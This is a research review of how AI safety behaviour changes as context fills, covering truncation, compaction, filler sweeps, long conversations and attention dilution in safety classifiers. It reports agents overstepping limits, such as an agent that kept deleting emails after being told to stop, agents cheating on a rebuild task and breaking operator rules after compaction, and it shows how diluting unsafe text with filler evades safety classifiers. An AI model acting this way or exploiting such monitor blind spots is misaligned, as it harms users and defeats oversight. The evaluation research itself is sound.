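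A token cap can also cut off a reasoning model before it refuses. In Verma's run with thinking on, reasoning used up the 256-token cap and accuracy was 8.4%. Under that cap, a model that would have refused after 400 tokens of reasoning never reaches its refusal. If the judge sees only the final answer, both the refusal rate and the harmful completion rate fall. If it also sees the reasoning, a passage that only discusses the harmful request might count against the model.

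A model can also return no answer at all. In *How to increase Ollama context length*, Curiositry (2026) ran a model that reads text from images. It returned empty output at Ollama's default context length of 4,096 tokens and real output at 10,240. A judge is unlikely to label an empty output harmful.

Fill sweeps are especially prone to cut-off answers because, once the window is nearly full, each added token of filler leaves one fewer for the answer. In a 4,096-token window, a 3,900-token prompt leaves only 196 tokens, which is in the range where most of Verma's answers were cut off. Evaluation software may lower the output limit automatically. Ali-Elganzory proposed a change to one evaluation program that does this to prevent overflow crashes. It prints a warning, but anyone who looks only at the final scores would miss that the longest prompts had the shortest answers.

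### When software summarises the history

Agents often fill their context windows with tool results, and most agent software responds with compaction. The software asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction typically starts when the window is 90 to 95% full.

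In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to take no action until she said so. It started deleting emails and kept going when she told it to stop. Yue's own explanation, quoted by Willison (2026), is that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*.

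Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, reproduced the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. Their agent had the same kind of instruction, and the software summarised the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept it.

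Repeating the instruction after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, lowered the count from 30 to 13, so the missing rule explains much of the change but not all. Wang and colleagues show one session in which the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

Chen separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long history. The seven models broke rules in 30% of trials after one compaction, and in none with the full history. One of them, GLM-5.1, never broke a rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but did so in 60% of trials when given a summary without the rule. When the rule was put back into the same summary, the rate fell to zero.

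The effect of compaction on company-specific rules, such as a ban on outside email, depended on where Chen put the rule. Violations did not increase when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. They rose by 50 points when it was in a user instruction, 45 in a stored memory and 33 in a tool result. For acts that models often refuse because of their training, such as revealing a customer's social security number, violations rose by only 6 points on average. A test of ordinary harmful requests may therefore show little effect from compaction, even if compaction makes an agent in the same setup break its operator's rules more often.

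Chen used very short summaries, which are more likely to omit the rule. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. But the problem also appeared in existing agent frameworks. With the summariser from LangMem, DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs. With a component of AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, it broke the rule in all 20 runs.

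Salle and colleagues found smaller losses in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 constraints. Wang and colleagues' summarisers kept only 17% on average, but most were small open models, and the researchers had inserted the constraints into unrelated conversations. Summaries of the real sessions lost 6% of the instructions about what to build and 37% of those about what to leave alone, and safety rules are usually of the second kind.

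In the same study, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, although the summarising prompt asked for constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Yet the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began. This limits the case against compaction, because a rule can disappear without changing what the agent does.

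The configured window affects whether constraints survive compaction in two opposing ways. A smaller window triggers compaction earlier, when the history is shorter. Wang and colleagues found that the better summarisers kept around 90% of constraints in 10,000-token histories of tool use, and far fewer at 100,000. But a smaller window also means more summaries, each written from the last. In Chen's experiments, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. In Salle and colleagues' runs, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first summary and 1.93 after the tenth. An evaluator who changes an agent's window therefore can't predict whether more or fewer constraints will survive, and should record the number of compactions in each trial.

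### How to detect a cut

The most direct check for truncation compares the number of tokens sent with the number processed, which Ollama returns as `prompt_eval_count`. In *Production Deployment of Gemma 4 on an 8GB GPU*, vericum sent a prompt of about 7,994 tokens to a 2,048-token window, and `prompt_eval_count` was 2,048. vericum's software raises an alarm whenever the count equals the window size.

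That alarm is useful but incomplete. For the same prompt in an 8,192-token window, vericum lists 8,192 processed tokens, more than the prompt's estimated length. The estimate was probably too low, in which case that run was cut as well. Exact counts from the model's own tokenizer would show whether it was. The alarm also misses cases in which Ollama drops whole messages. In the worked example, dropping the document leaves 600 tokens, far below the limit of 4,096. surajyadav91, using an older version, saw counts stop at 1,026 in a 2,048-token window. Any difference between the number of tokens sent and the number processed needs an explanation, whether or not the window looks full.

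The evaluator should save the stop reason for each answer. According to the forum thread *Output truncated without reason*, vLLM returns `length` when an answer ends because it reached a token limit. The evaluator should report the share of these answers beside the refusal rate at every context length, split by the judge's label. If 40% of the answers labelled safe stopped at the limit, for example, the evaluator should rerun those prompts with more room for the answer. The stop reason doesn't show whether the model received the whole prompt, because a model that never received the safety rule can still finish its answer normally.

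A marker string can show whether the front of the prompt was cut off. The evaluator puts a random code next to the safety rule and, in a separate run, replaces the final request with a question of the same length that asks for the code. The code goes beside the rule because some engines keep the first few tokens and delete what follows. A model can also overlook a code in a long text, so the evaluator should run the same prompt with a larger window as a control. If the model returns the code at 8,192 tokens but not at 4,096, the smaller window probably cut it off. A second code at the start of the document detects software that keeps the system prompt and drops the document.

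Markers are less reliable after compaction, because a summary may keep the code but omit the rule, or the reverse. The evaluator therefore has to save each summary and check whether it still contains the rule.

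## Do refusals and harmful actions change as the context fills?

Refusal rates can change as the prompt gets longer, even when the whole prompt fits in the context window, the software removes none of it and the answer has room to finish. Whether they rise or fall depends on the model. In one experiment that gave every model the same filler, GPT-4.1-nano refused about eight times as often at 200,000 tokens as with a short prompt, while Grok 4 Fast refused at most half as often.

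### Agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya and colleagues ran their fill sweep on *AgentHarm*, whose public test set has 44 harmful tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. Each task comes in four versions. The researchers used the easiest, which names the first tool to call and lists the steps, so that poor planning would be less likely to cause a low score. They also ran harmless tasks and repeated each condition with at least three random seeds. Each of the 44 harmful tasks counts for 2.3 percentage points.

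The main results come from random tokens placed after the task description.

| Model | Listed input limit | Refusals on harmful tasks as filler grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M tokens | From about 5% to about 40% at 200K, then lower at 800K |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | From about 80% to either 40% or 10% at 200K |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | A slight fall up to 50K, then a jump near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Very high at every length up to 150K |

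As the context filled, GPT-4.1-nano went from refusing about two of 44 tasks to refusing about 18, and its harm score fell to roughly a third of its starting value. Refusals explain only part of that fall, because its score on harmless tasks also halved, from 80% to 40%. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000, but its scores dropped further. The paper gives 10,000 tokens as the start of the rise in refusals in one passage and 50,000 in another.

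The size of Grok 4 Fast's change is also uncertain. According to the abstract, its refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% with 200,000 tokens of filler, but according to the results section, it halved at that length, which would be a fall to about 40%. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, so only the direction of the change is safe to cite.

Grok 4 Fast refused less often at longer context lengths, but its scores on harmful and harmless tasks both dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and the harmless score reached zero at 200,000. Reporting only refusals would make the model look less safe at that length, while reporting only harmful completions would make it look safer.

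DeepSeek-V3.1 probably never received the full 200,000 tokens of filler. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers capped filler at each model's input limit, which would be 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek. They recounted the random filler with DeepSeek's own tokenizer and adjusted their graphs, but this does not explain the scores they report for 200,000 tokens. A cautious reader would treat the results as extending only to about 128,000 tokens. Within that range, the harm score rose a little up to 50,000 tokens as refusals dipped, then returned to about its starting level when refusals jumped near the limit.

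GPT-5's refusal rate did not fall with length, though the researchers stopped at 150,000 tokens because the model could not handle 200,000. GPT-5 often declines by offering a harmless alternative, which the standard judge missed, so they used a stronger judge with a stricter prompt for this model. Comparing refusal rates across lengths within one model is therefore more reliable than comparing them between models.

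An agent can also refuse too late, after it has called at least one tool. Hadeliya and colleagues counted these refusals separately from immediate ones. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with filler, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Since *AgentHarm* counts both kinds as refusals, an evaluator should record the step at which each one occurs.

The position and type of filler also affected the harm score. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, the score fell faster when the filler came after the task than when it came before. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by Wikipedia text, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast did not show this order.

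Some refusals could also have come from a hosting provider's safety filter rather than the model. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals at long lengths. This matters most for GPT-4.1-nano, because the rise in its refusal rate from 5% to 40% suggests greater caution only if the model was reacting to the harmful task.

### Harmful instructions with long documents

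People give models long documents more often than they give agents 100,000 random tokens. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 cases built from web pages on risky subjects. The documents average 5,424 words, or about 7,000 tokens. For each one, annotators wrote an instruction likely to draw a harmful answer, such as a role-play request for advice on laundering money. The researchers tested 16 models on the instructions with and without the documents.

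Every model had a lower safety rate when the prompt included the document, with drops ranging from 12.2 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 60.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Good results on short prompts did not predict how well a model did on long ones. For example, Llama-3.1-8B ranked second of eight open models on the instruction alone but seventh with the document.

However, the long score is stricter than the short one. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. A short case needs only one safe answer. If a model answered safely 74% of the time, independently at each position, it would score 55% on the long cases even if the document had no effect.

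The published totals limit how much of the fall this rule can explain. Let B be the share of cases that are safe at both positions. The remaining cases are safe at one position at most, so the safety rate averaged over the two positions cannot exceed

B + (1 − B)/2 = (1 + B)/2

| Model | Instruction alone | Document, safe at both positions | Highest possible average for one position |
|---|---|---|---|
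| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2% | 37.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 56.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate must have fallen by at least 17 points on an equal comparison. The rates of GPT-4o mini and five other models in the full results might not have fallen at all. These limits are extreme, because a model that answers a request safely in one position will often do so in the other. The true falls probably lie between these limits and the published figures.

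The short test may also be too easy in some cases. If the instruction is to summarise or rewrite a text but the prompt contains no text, the model may reply with a request for it, and a judge would count that as safe.

In a separate test, Lu and colleagues varied the length of the document in 200 of the longest cases, keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the risky subject in the shorter versions. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply between no document and the shortest version, about 500 words, and then barely changed. If the rule requiring two safe answers applied here too, it would explain some of that first drop but not the steady decline of the Llama models, because the rule would be the same at every length above zero.

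### Stated requests and aims the model must infer

The widest test of newer models used ordinary books as filler. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 100 harmful requests with no filler and with inputs of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The input stated the request outright in one condition, and the model had to infer the harmful aim in the others.

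They measure the share of answers that a judge did not give the top mark for fulfilling the harmful aim. This share is close to 100% minus the harmful completion rate. It differs from a refusal rate because it also counts partly harmful answers as safe, along with answers from a model that overlooked the request.

| Share of answers counted as safe | No filler | 16K tokens | 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
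| Stated requests, average of 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Stated requests, Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 55% |
| Inferred aims, average of 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Inferred aims, GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Inferred aims, GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Inferred aims, Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 44% | 64% | 60% |

Input length made little difference to most models when the request was stated outright. Nine of the 15 still scored 98% or more at 64,000 tokens. The average fell from 100% to 95%, and over half of that fall came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fulfilled none of the requests in short inputs but almost half in long ones.

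Having to infer the aim lowered the average more than length did, from 100% to 55% even with no filler. Adding filler lowered it another 12 points by 16,000 tokens and only one more by 64,000. The average again combines rises and falls. Qwen3-next-80b-thinking gained 16 points between no filler and 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 fell and then partly recovered. Each model's figure for inferred aims comes from 300 answers, so differences of a few points could be chance, but a gain of 16 is unlikely to be.

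The effect of length also depended on how much the model reasoned. Fu and colleagues repeated the inferred-aim tests on GPT-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b | No filler | 64K tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 60 points |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 51 points |
| High | 92% | 63% | 29 points |

Medium and high effort give almost the same result with no filler, but they are 23 points apart at 64,000 tokens. An evaluator who chose the effort level using short prompts would see no reason to choose high effort. A fill sweep therefore needs the same effort level throughout and an output limit high enough for the reasoning to finish.

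### Does filler stand in for a real history?

In these three studies, researchers chose the text that filled the context. In normal use, much of that text comes from the model's own replies, tool results and the user's follow-up messages. Filler is easy to produce and control, but it is a good substitute only if models respond to it as they would to a real history of the same length.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructed goal over time, changes as the context fills. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats goal drift as a separate problem from falling accuracy. Arike and colleagues had an agent manage a simulated investment fund. In the relevant experiment, they told it to cut the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size.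 They then measured how well it switched back to cutting emissions. One score is how far the share of money the agent put into low-emission companies fell below the share in an undisturbed run, so 60% instead of 80% gives a drift of 0.2. Another measures its failure to sell the profitable, polluting stocks it had bought earlier.

Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, when its history exceeded 90,000 tokens.

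Arike and colleagues then replaced the whole profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. During the later phase, the agent still received emails and news articles that pushed it towards profit. Drift was much lower than with the real history and barely grew with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks. A sweep with this filler would have missed most of the drift.

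The result has limits. A repeated token is less like normal text than the fiction or Wikipedia articles used in other studies. Replacing the profit phase also removed the agent's earlier trades, so the agent had no established pattern of trading to change. And its task was to follow an investment goal, which is different from refusing a harmful request. Still, the experiment shows that adding tokens is not enough to reproduce what happens in a long agent run.

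Filler can also make a long context look more damaging than it would be in real use. Grok 4 Fast failed even harmless tasks after 100,000 tokens of random text, but that may not predict how it would do after 100,000 tokens of its own work. The email agent that Wang and colleagues tested, by contrast, followed its instruction through long histories of its own work until compaction. The models and tasks differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

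The subject of the text also matters. On 400 *LongSafety* cases, Lu and colleagues compared the original document with random words and with an unrelated document of the same length. All four models tested were least safe with the original. Attackers can also fill a context with examples chosen to weaken refusals, and adding more examples can make the attack more successful.

### Newer agents in the same simulation

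In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund simulation with newer models. The agents' goal was now profit, and messages over 30 steps pressed them to favour the environment. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed zero or near-zero drift.

The newer models did worse when they took over a run that had already gone wrong. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted over 30 steps, then let them continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Each of these models had stayed on course through 30 steps of its own, so the drift came from the content of the history rather than its length.

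In another test, the agents had to switch goals partway through, and most models drifted more when the first phase lasted 32 steps than when it lasted 16. After taking over the longer run, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within 10 steps. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money correctly but did not sell the old stocks. Failing to undo earlier decisions and losing track of the goal are different problems, but both raise the drift score.

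A high drift score doesn't always mean greater harm. In a second simulation, Menon and colleagues told agents to run an emergency-room queue that put insured patients first, while messages urged them to put the sickest first. An agent that began prioritizing the sickest patients was scored as drifting. Most of the newer models kept to their instructions over 45 steps. These tests measure whether an agent keeps obeying its operator, and obedience protects people only if the operator's instructions are good.

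### Long conversations

The largest declines come from conversations in which a user keeps asking. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful prompts, one about medical advice and one about weapons. Another copy of the same model played the persistent user, and a safety classifier labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. They ran 2,500 conversations per model and prompt at the longest length.

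| Point in the conversation | Replies labelled safe, range over models and prompts |
|---|---|
| 1st reply | 85–100% |
| 6th reply | 38–61% |
| 51st reply | 15–44% |

Most of the fall came early. On the medical prompt, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 90% to 46% over the first five further replies, then to 28% over the next 45. If messages averaged 300 tokens, the sixth reply would arrive before the conversation reached 4,000 tokens. That is very short for a fill sweep, so length alone is unlikely to explain the early fall.

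Salmani and Lewis do not claim that context length causes the decline. Each turn lengthens the context, but it also adds another request and another reply from the model. They found that the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful later on, while the model's replies continued to get worse. Harsher requests therefore can't explain the whole decline, although a mild follow-up can still pursue the same aim. The experiment used only two prompts, so it shows that such declines happen but provides little evidence of how common they are.

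Constraints can also accumulate over a conversation. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) measured how often models satisfied all the constraints in force at each turn. Under one of the methods it tested, the rate fell from 72% at the first turn to 6% at the tenth for Qwen3-8B, and from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces these falls. Suppose each turn adds one constraint, and the model meets each constraint with the probability it showed at the first turn. The chance of meeting all ten is then 0.72¹⁰, or 4%, for Qwen3-8B and 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, for gpt-oss-120b. This is only a rough check, because the real constraints need not be equally hard or arrive one per turn. But it shows that accuracy can fall sharply over ten turns even if the model handles each constraint as well as it did at the start. Evaluators who add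 constraints as the context grows should therefore score each one separately.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift from the user's instructions levelled off in both synthetic and realistic conversations, and that it settled at a lower level when the model was reminded of the goal. In Salmani and Lewis's conversations, by contrast, replies were still getting less safe near the end, perhaps because the user kept pressing for a harmful answer.

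OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, as quoted in the press report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. The company said, for example, that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to recognise risk that emerges gradually.

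In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. This supports testing long runs directly, since short tests had missed the problem. It doesn't show that length was the cause, because a model that works alone for a long time also takes more actions and encounters more unusual situations.

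### Direction, onset and model generation

The studies differ in what filled the context and in what they counted, which accounts for some of their disagreement.

| Study | What filled the context | Measure | First clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Random tokens, prose or other tasks | Refusals and harm score | 5K to 50K tokens, depending on the model |
| Lu and colleagues | Web documents | Safe answers at both positions | About 500 words for GPT-4o; gradual for Llama 3.1 |
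| Fu and colleagues | Books | Answers that did not fully meet the harmful aim | By 16K tokens, the shortest filler tested |
| Arike and colleagues | The agent's own history | Drift from the goal | 16 steps for GPT-4o mini |
| Menon and colleagues | The agent's own history, or another agent's | Drift from the goal | None over 30 steps of pressure for the newer models |
| Salmani and Lewis | A persistent user and the model's replies | Replies labelled safe | Around the second reply |

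Only Hadeliya and colleagues report refusals as a separate rate, and only their study found a model that clearly refused more as the context filled. Other studies may have missed similar increases because their measures count every harmless answer as safe, whether the model refused, misunderstood the task or overlooked the request. Under those measures, GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals might have looked like a small gain in safety or no change.

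These results show no common length at which refusals or harmful actions start to change. The onset lengths vary partly because of which lengths the researchers chose to test. Fu and colleagues took no measurements between zero and 16,000 tokens, so their results can't distinguish a drop at 2,000 tokens from one at 15,000. Histories measured in steps or replies are even harder to compare with filler measured in tokens. The claim that safety starts to fail at a fixed length, such as 100,000 tokens, is supported only for particular models on particular tasks.

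Newer models often hold up better, though not always. OpenAI's GPT-5 family did well in several of these tests. GPT-5 kept refusing *AgentHarm* tasks up to 150,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 resisted drift, and both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored 100% on stated requests at 64,000. Google's newer Flash model did worse than the older one. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safe answers to 91% of stated requests and Gemini 3 Flash to 55%, although both scored 100% without filler. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100% on stated requests but fell from 81% to 52% when it had to infer the aim.

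None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra. The longest input in the test by Fu and colleagues would fill about 6% of its window.

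## Is the cause length itself or what fills the context?

Suppose an evaluator puts 30,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in front of a 50-token harmful request, and the model refuses less often than before. Besides making the prompt longer, the added text reduces the request's share of the prompt from 100% to less than 0.2%, moves its start from position 1 to position 30,001, and may deal with a similar subject. Any of these changes could have lowered the refusal rate, and the remedy depends on which one did. If the cause is length itself, only a shorter prompt will help, but if it is the similar text, an operator can remove that text and keep the rest.

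### What changes when text is added

| Property | Filler before the request | Filler after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | Grows | Grows |
| Share of the prompt held by the request | Falls | Falls |
| Position of the request | Moves later | Stays the same |
| Distance from the request to the answer | Stays the same | Grows |
| Competition from similar content | Depends on the filler | Depends on the filler |

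Only filler before the request also changes the vectors that the model computes for the request.

Some of these properties depend on each other arithmetically. A passage of r tokens makes up r/L of a prompt of L tokens, so doubling the prompt's length halves the passage's share. A fill sweep that uses one fixed request therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of share, however many lengths it covers. The tokens before the request, in the request and after it also add up to L, so an evaluator can't change the length while keeping both position and distance fixed.

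### Dilution in the attention formula

Dilution follows from the way attention turns scores into weights. Take n relevant tokens and m filler tokens. Suppose every filler token has the attention score s and every relevant token has the score s + Δ. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the relevant tokens together receive

share = n·e^(s+Δ) / (n·e^(s+Δ) + m·e^s) = n·e^Δ / (n·e^Δ + m)

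The common factor e^s cancels, leaving only the gap Δ and the two token counts. With 50 relevant tokens and a gap of 4, n·e^Δ is about 2,730, so the relevant passage carries about as much weight as 2,730 tokens of filler.

| Filler tokens | Total tokens | Passage's share of the text | Passage's share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 1,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 2,730 | 2,780 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 7,950 | 8,000 | 0.6% | 26% |
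| 31,950 | 32,000 | 0.16% | 8% |

The gap would have to grow from 4 to about 7.5 to keep 74% of attention on the passage at 32,000 tokens. So a model that separates relevant from irrelevant text more sharply can resist a lot of dilution.

This illustrates a single attention head. A real model has many heads in each of many layers, the filler tokens don't all have the same score, and some heads may give almost no attention to the request at any length. A fall from 74% to 8% in one head does not mean that refusals fall by the same proportion.

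### Dilution in safety classifiers

The most direct evidence for dilution in a safety task comes from safety classifiers, models that read a prompt or an answer and label it safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 of these models, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, for 15 configurations in total. They took safe and unsafe texts from 17 existing benchmarks and surrounded each one with Wikipedia text, after removing passages that a set of classifiers had flagged. The total length ran from 256 to 32,768 words, the latter being about 43,700 tokens at OpenAI's rough ratio of 75 words to 100 tokens.

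As a control, the unsafe text was repeated until it filled the whole input. The input grew as before, but unsafe text made up 100% of it at every length.

| Unsafe texts that the classifiers caught | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounded by neutral text | 76.04% | 25.10% | 51 points |
| Repeated to fill the input | 85.41% | 67.50% | 18 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the main cause of the decline. Recall on safe texts fell by only 1.3 points on average, so the classifiers were increasingly labelling everything safe rather than failing at random.

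The 33 points in the table reflect position as well as dilution, because repetition removes both effects by putting copies of the unsafe text at the start, at the end and everywhere between. When neutral text surrounded the prompts, the classifiers caught passages at either end more often than passages in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and by 31 points at 16,384 words. The 18 points for length may also include failures that have little to do with length as such. For example, WildGuard uses Mistral-7B-v0.3 as its base, and the longest inputs exceed that model's claimed limit of 32K tokens.

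The average also combines very different results. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell from 84% to 69%. At the longest length, WildGuard gave no readable verdict on 40% of inputs, and the researchers counted those as errors.

To look for a mechanism, Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the classifiers at the last token before the verdict. Attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs. They also measured the logit margin, the model's raw score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The margin shrank in all six, and for several models it fell below zero on many inputs, which changes the verdict to safe. When the unsafe text filled the input, attention to it rose with length and the margin did not consistently fall. Across the 48 combinations of model and length, lower attention went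 with a smaller margin even after the researchers controlled for length (a partial correlation of 0.65), and a smaller margin went with lower recall (0.83).

Correlations like these do not establish a cause, so the researchers also changed the attention directly. They picked the 5% of heads that most reliably singled out the unsafe passage and multiplied those heads' attention to it by a factor of up to eight. Recall rose by as much as 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. This shows that attention to the passage affects the classification, but the change recovered only a small part of the lost recall.

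Another of their tests is weaker than it looks because its control contained no unsafe passage. When they hid everything except the unsafe passage, recall on long inputs rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead showed only an equal amount of random filler, recall was 24.0%. They take this as evidence that shortening the input is not what helps, but the 24.0% is just how often the classifiers flagged harmless text. A better control would have shown the passage with a little filler around it.

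Recall also fell when the filler was not Wikipedia text. In a smaller test with the same six classifiers, it fell by 41 points with real chat conversations, 35 with computer code and 33 with Chinese text. Cutting the input into short pieces and checking each one restored most of the performance, but it also gave the classifier many more chances to raise a false alarm. With 64-word pieces, the six classifiers flagged 75% of safe inputs that were 32,768 words long, compared with 22% of those that were 256 words long.

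*LongGuard* tested classifiers, so its result may not carry over to whether chat models refuse requests. A classifier fails if it overlooks a harmful passage anywhere in its input, but a chat model that overlooks a harmful request can't carry it out. The result does apply directly to evaluations that use a safety classifier as the judge. If the judge reads the whole transcript, it may miss harmful answers more often as the filler grows, which would make the harmful completion rate appear to fall even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Showing the judge only the request and the answer avoids most of this problem.

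### The case that length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that longer inputs make models perform worse even when they find everything they need. They split test problems into the evidence and the question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the two. To check that the model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to recite the problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 97% of the problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, both with and without 30,000 tokens of essays inserted. Its accuracy on those problems still fell from 63% to 39%.

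They then made the filler less distracting. One version used whitespace, and another masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it but it still took up positions. Finally, they put whitespace before the evidence and the question directly after it, so that the distance between the evidence and the question did not change. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's losses with 30,000 tokens of each kind of filler.

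| Task | Score without filler | Essays between | Whitespace between | Masked filler between | Whitespace before both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up listed variables | 96–97% | −85 | −48 | −50 | −20 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86–88% | −12 | −7 | −20 | −7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63% | −24 | −20 | −21 | −19 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57% | −48 | −32 | −50 | −18 |

The last column is the best evidence for their view. The evidence and question are together at the end of the prompt, and the filler contains nothing that could mislead the model. Scores still fell by 7 to 20 points, and a Mistral model's scores fell by 8 to 17. The researchers ran each experiment only once, but drops of this size on all four tasks are unlikely to be noise.

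Whitespace filler still dilutes attention, because the model can attend to every whitespace token and 30,000 of them add 30,000 terms to the softmax sum. Only masking removes the filler from that sum, so the dispute depends on whether masking is a fair test.

Results for the hosted models were mixed. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82% to 15% on MMLU. This is below the score of about 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form.

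### The case against masking

Liu (2026) objects in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that masking creates a situation that did not occur in the model's training. The evidence might end at position 100 and the question start at position 30,100, with nothing visible in between. Ordinary text has no such gaps, so a drop in performance under masking could come from the gap rather than the length.

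Liu tested this with a simple lookup task. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, and Liu ran the same prompts with it visible and masked. At 32K tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with visible filler and 0.48 to 0.54 with masked filler. Both versions had the same length and positions, so if length were enough to cause the loss, accuracy should have fallen at least as much with visible filler.

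Some of Du and colleagues' results also suggest that masking itself does harm. Masking lowered Llama's score more than visible whitespace did on mathematics (20 points against 7) and on programming (50 against 32). If masking only hid a distraction, it should not have made the model worse.

Liu's evidence is narrow, though. The main experiments used five models of at most 3 billion parameters, and only Qwen2.5-1.5B was tested with visible neutral filler up to 32K tokens. Masking did much less damage on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. OLMo-2-1B lost some accuracy even with visible neutral filler, scoring 0.91 at 2,048 tokens. More importantly, looking up a code is a retrieval task, so perfect scores on it don't contradict Du and colleagues' claim that models do worse at using information they have already retrieved.

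The two sides come closest in a small test that Liu ran on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 tokens of filler.

| Filler | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace, visible | 36.0% |

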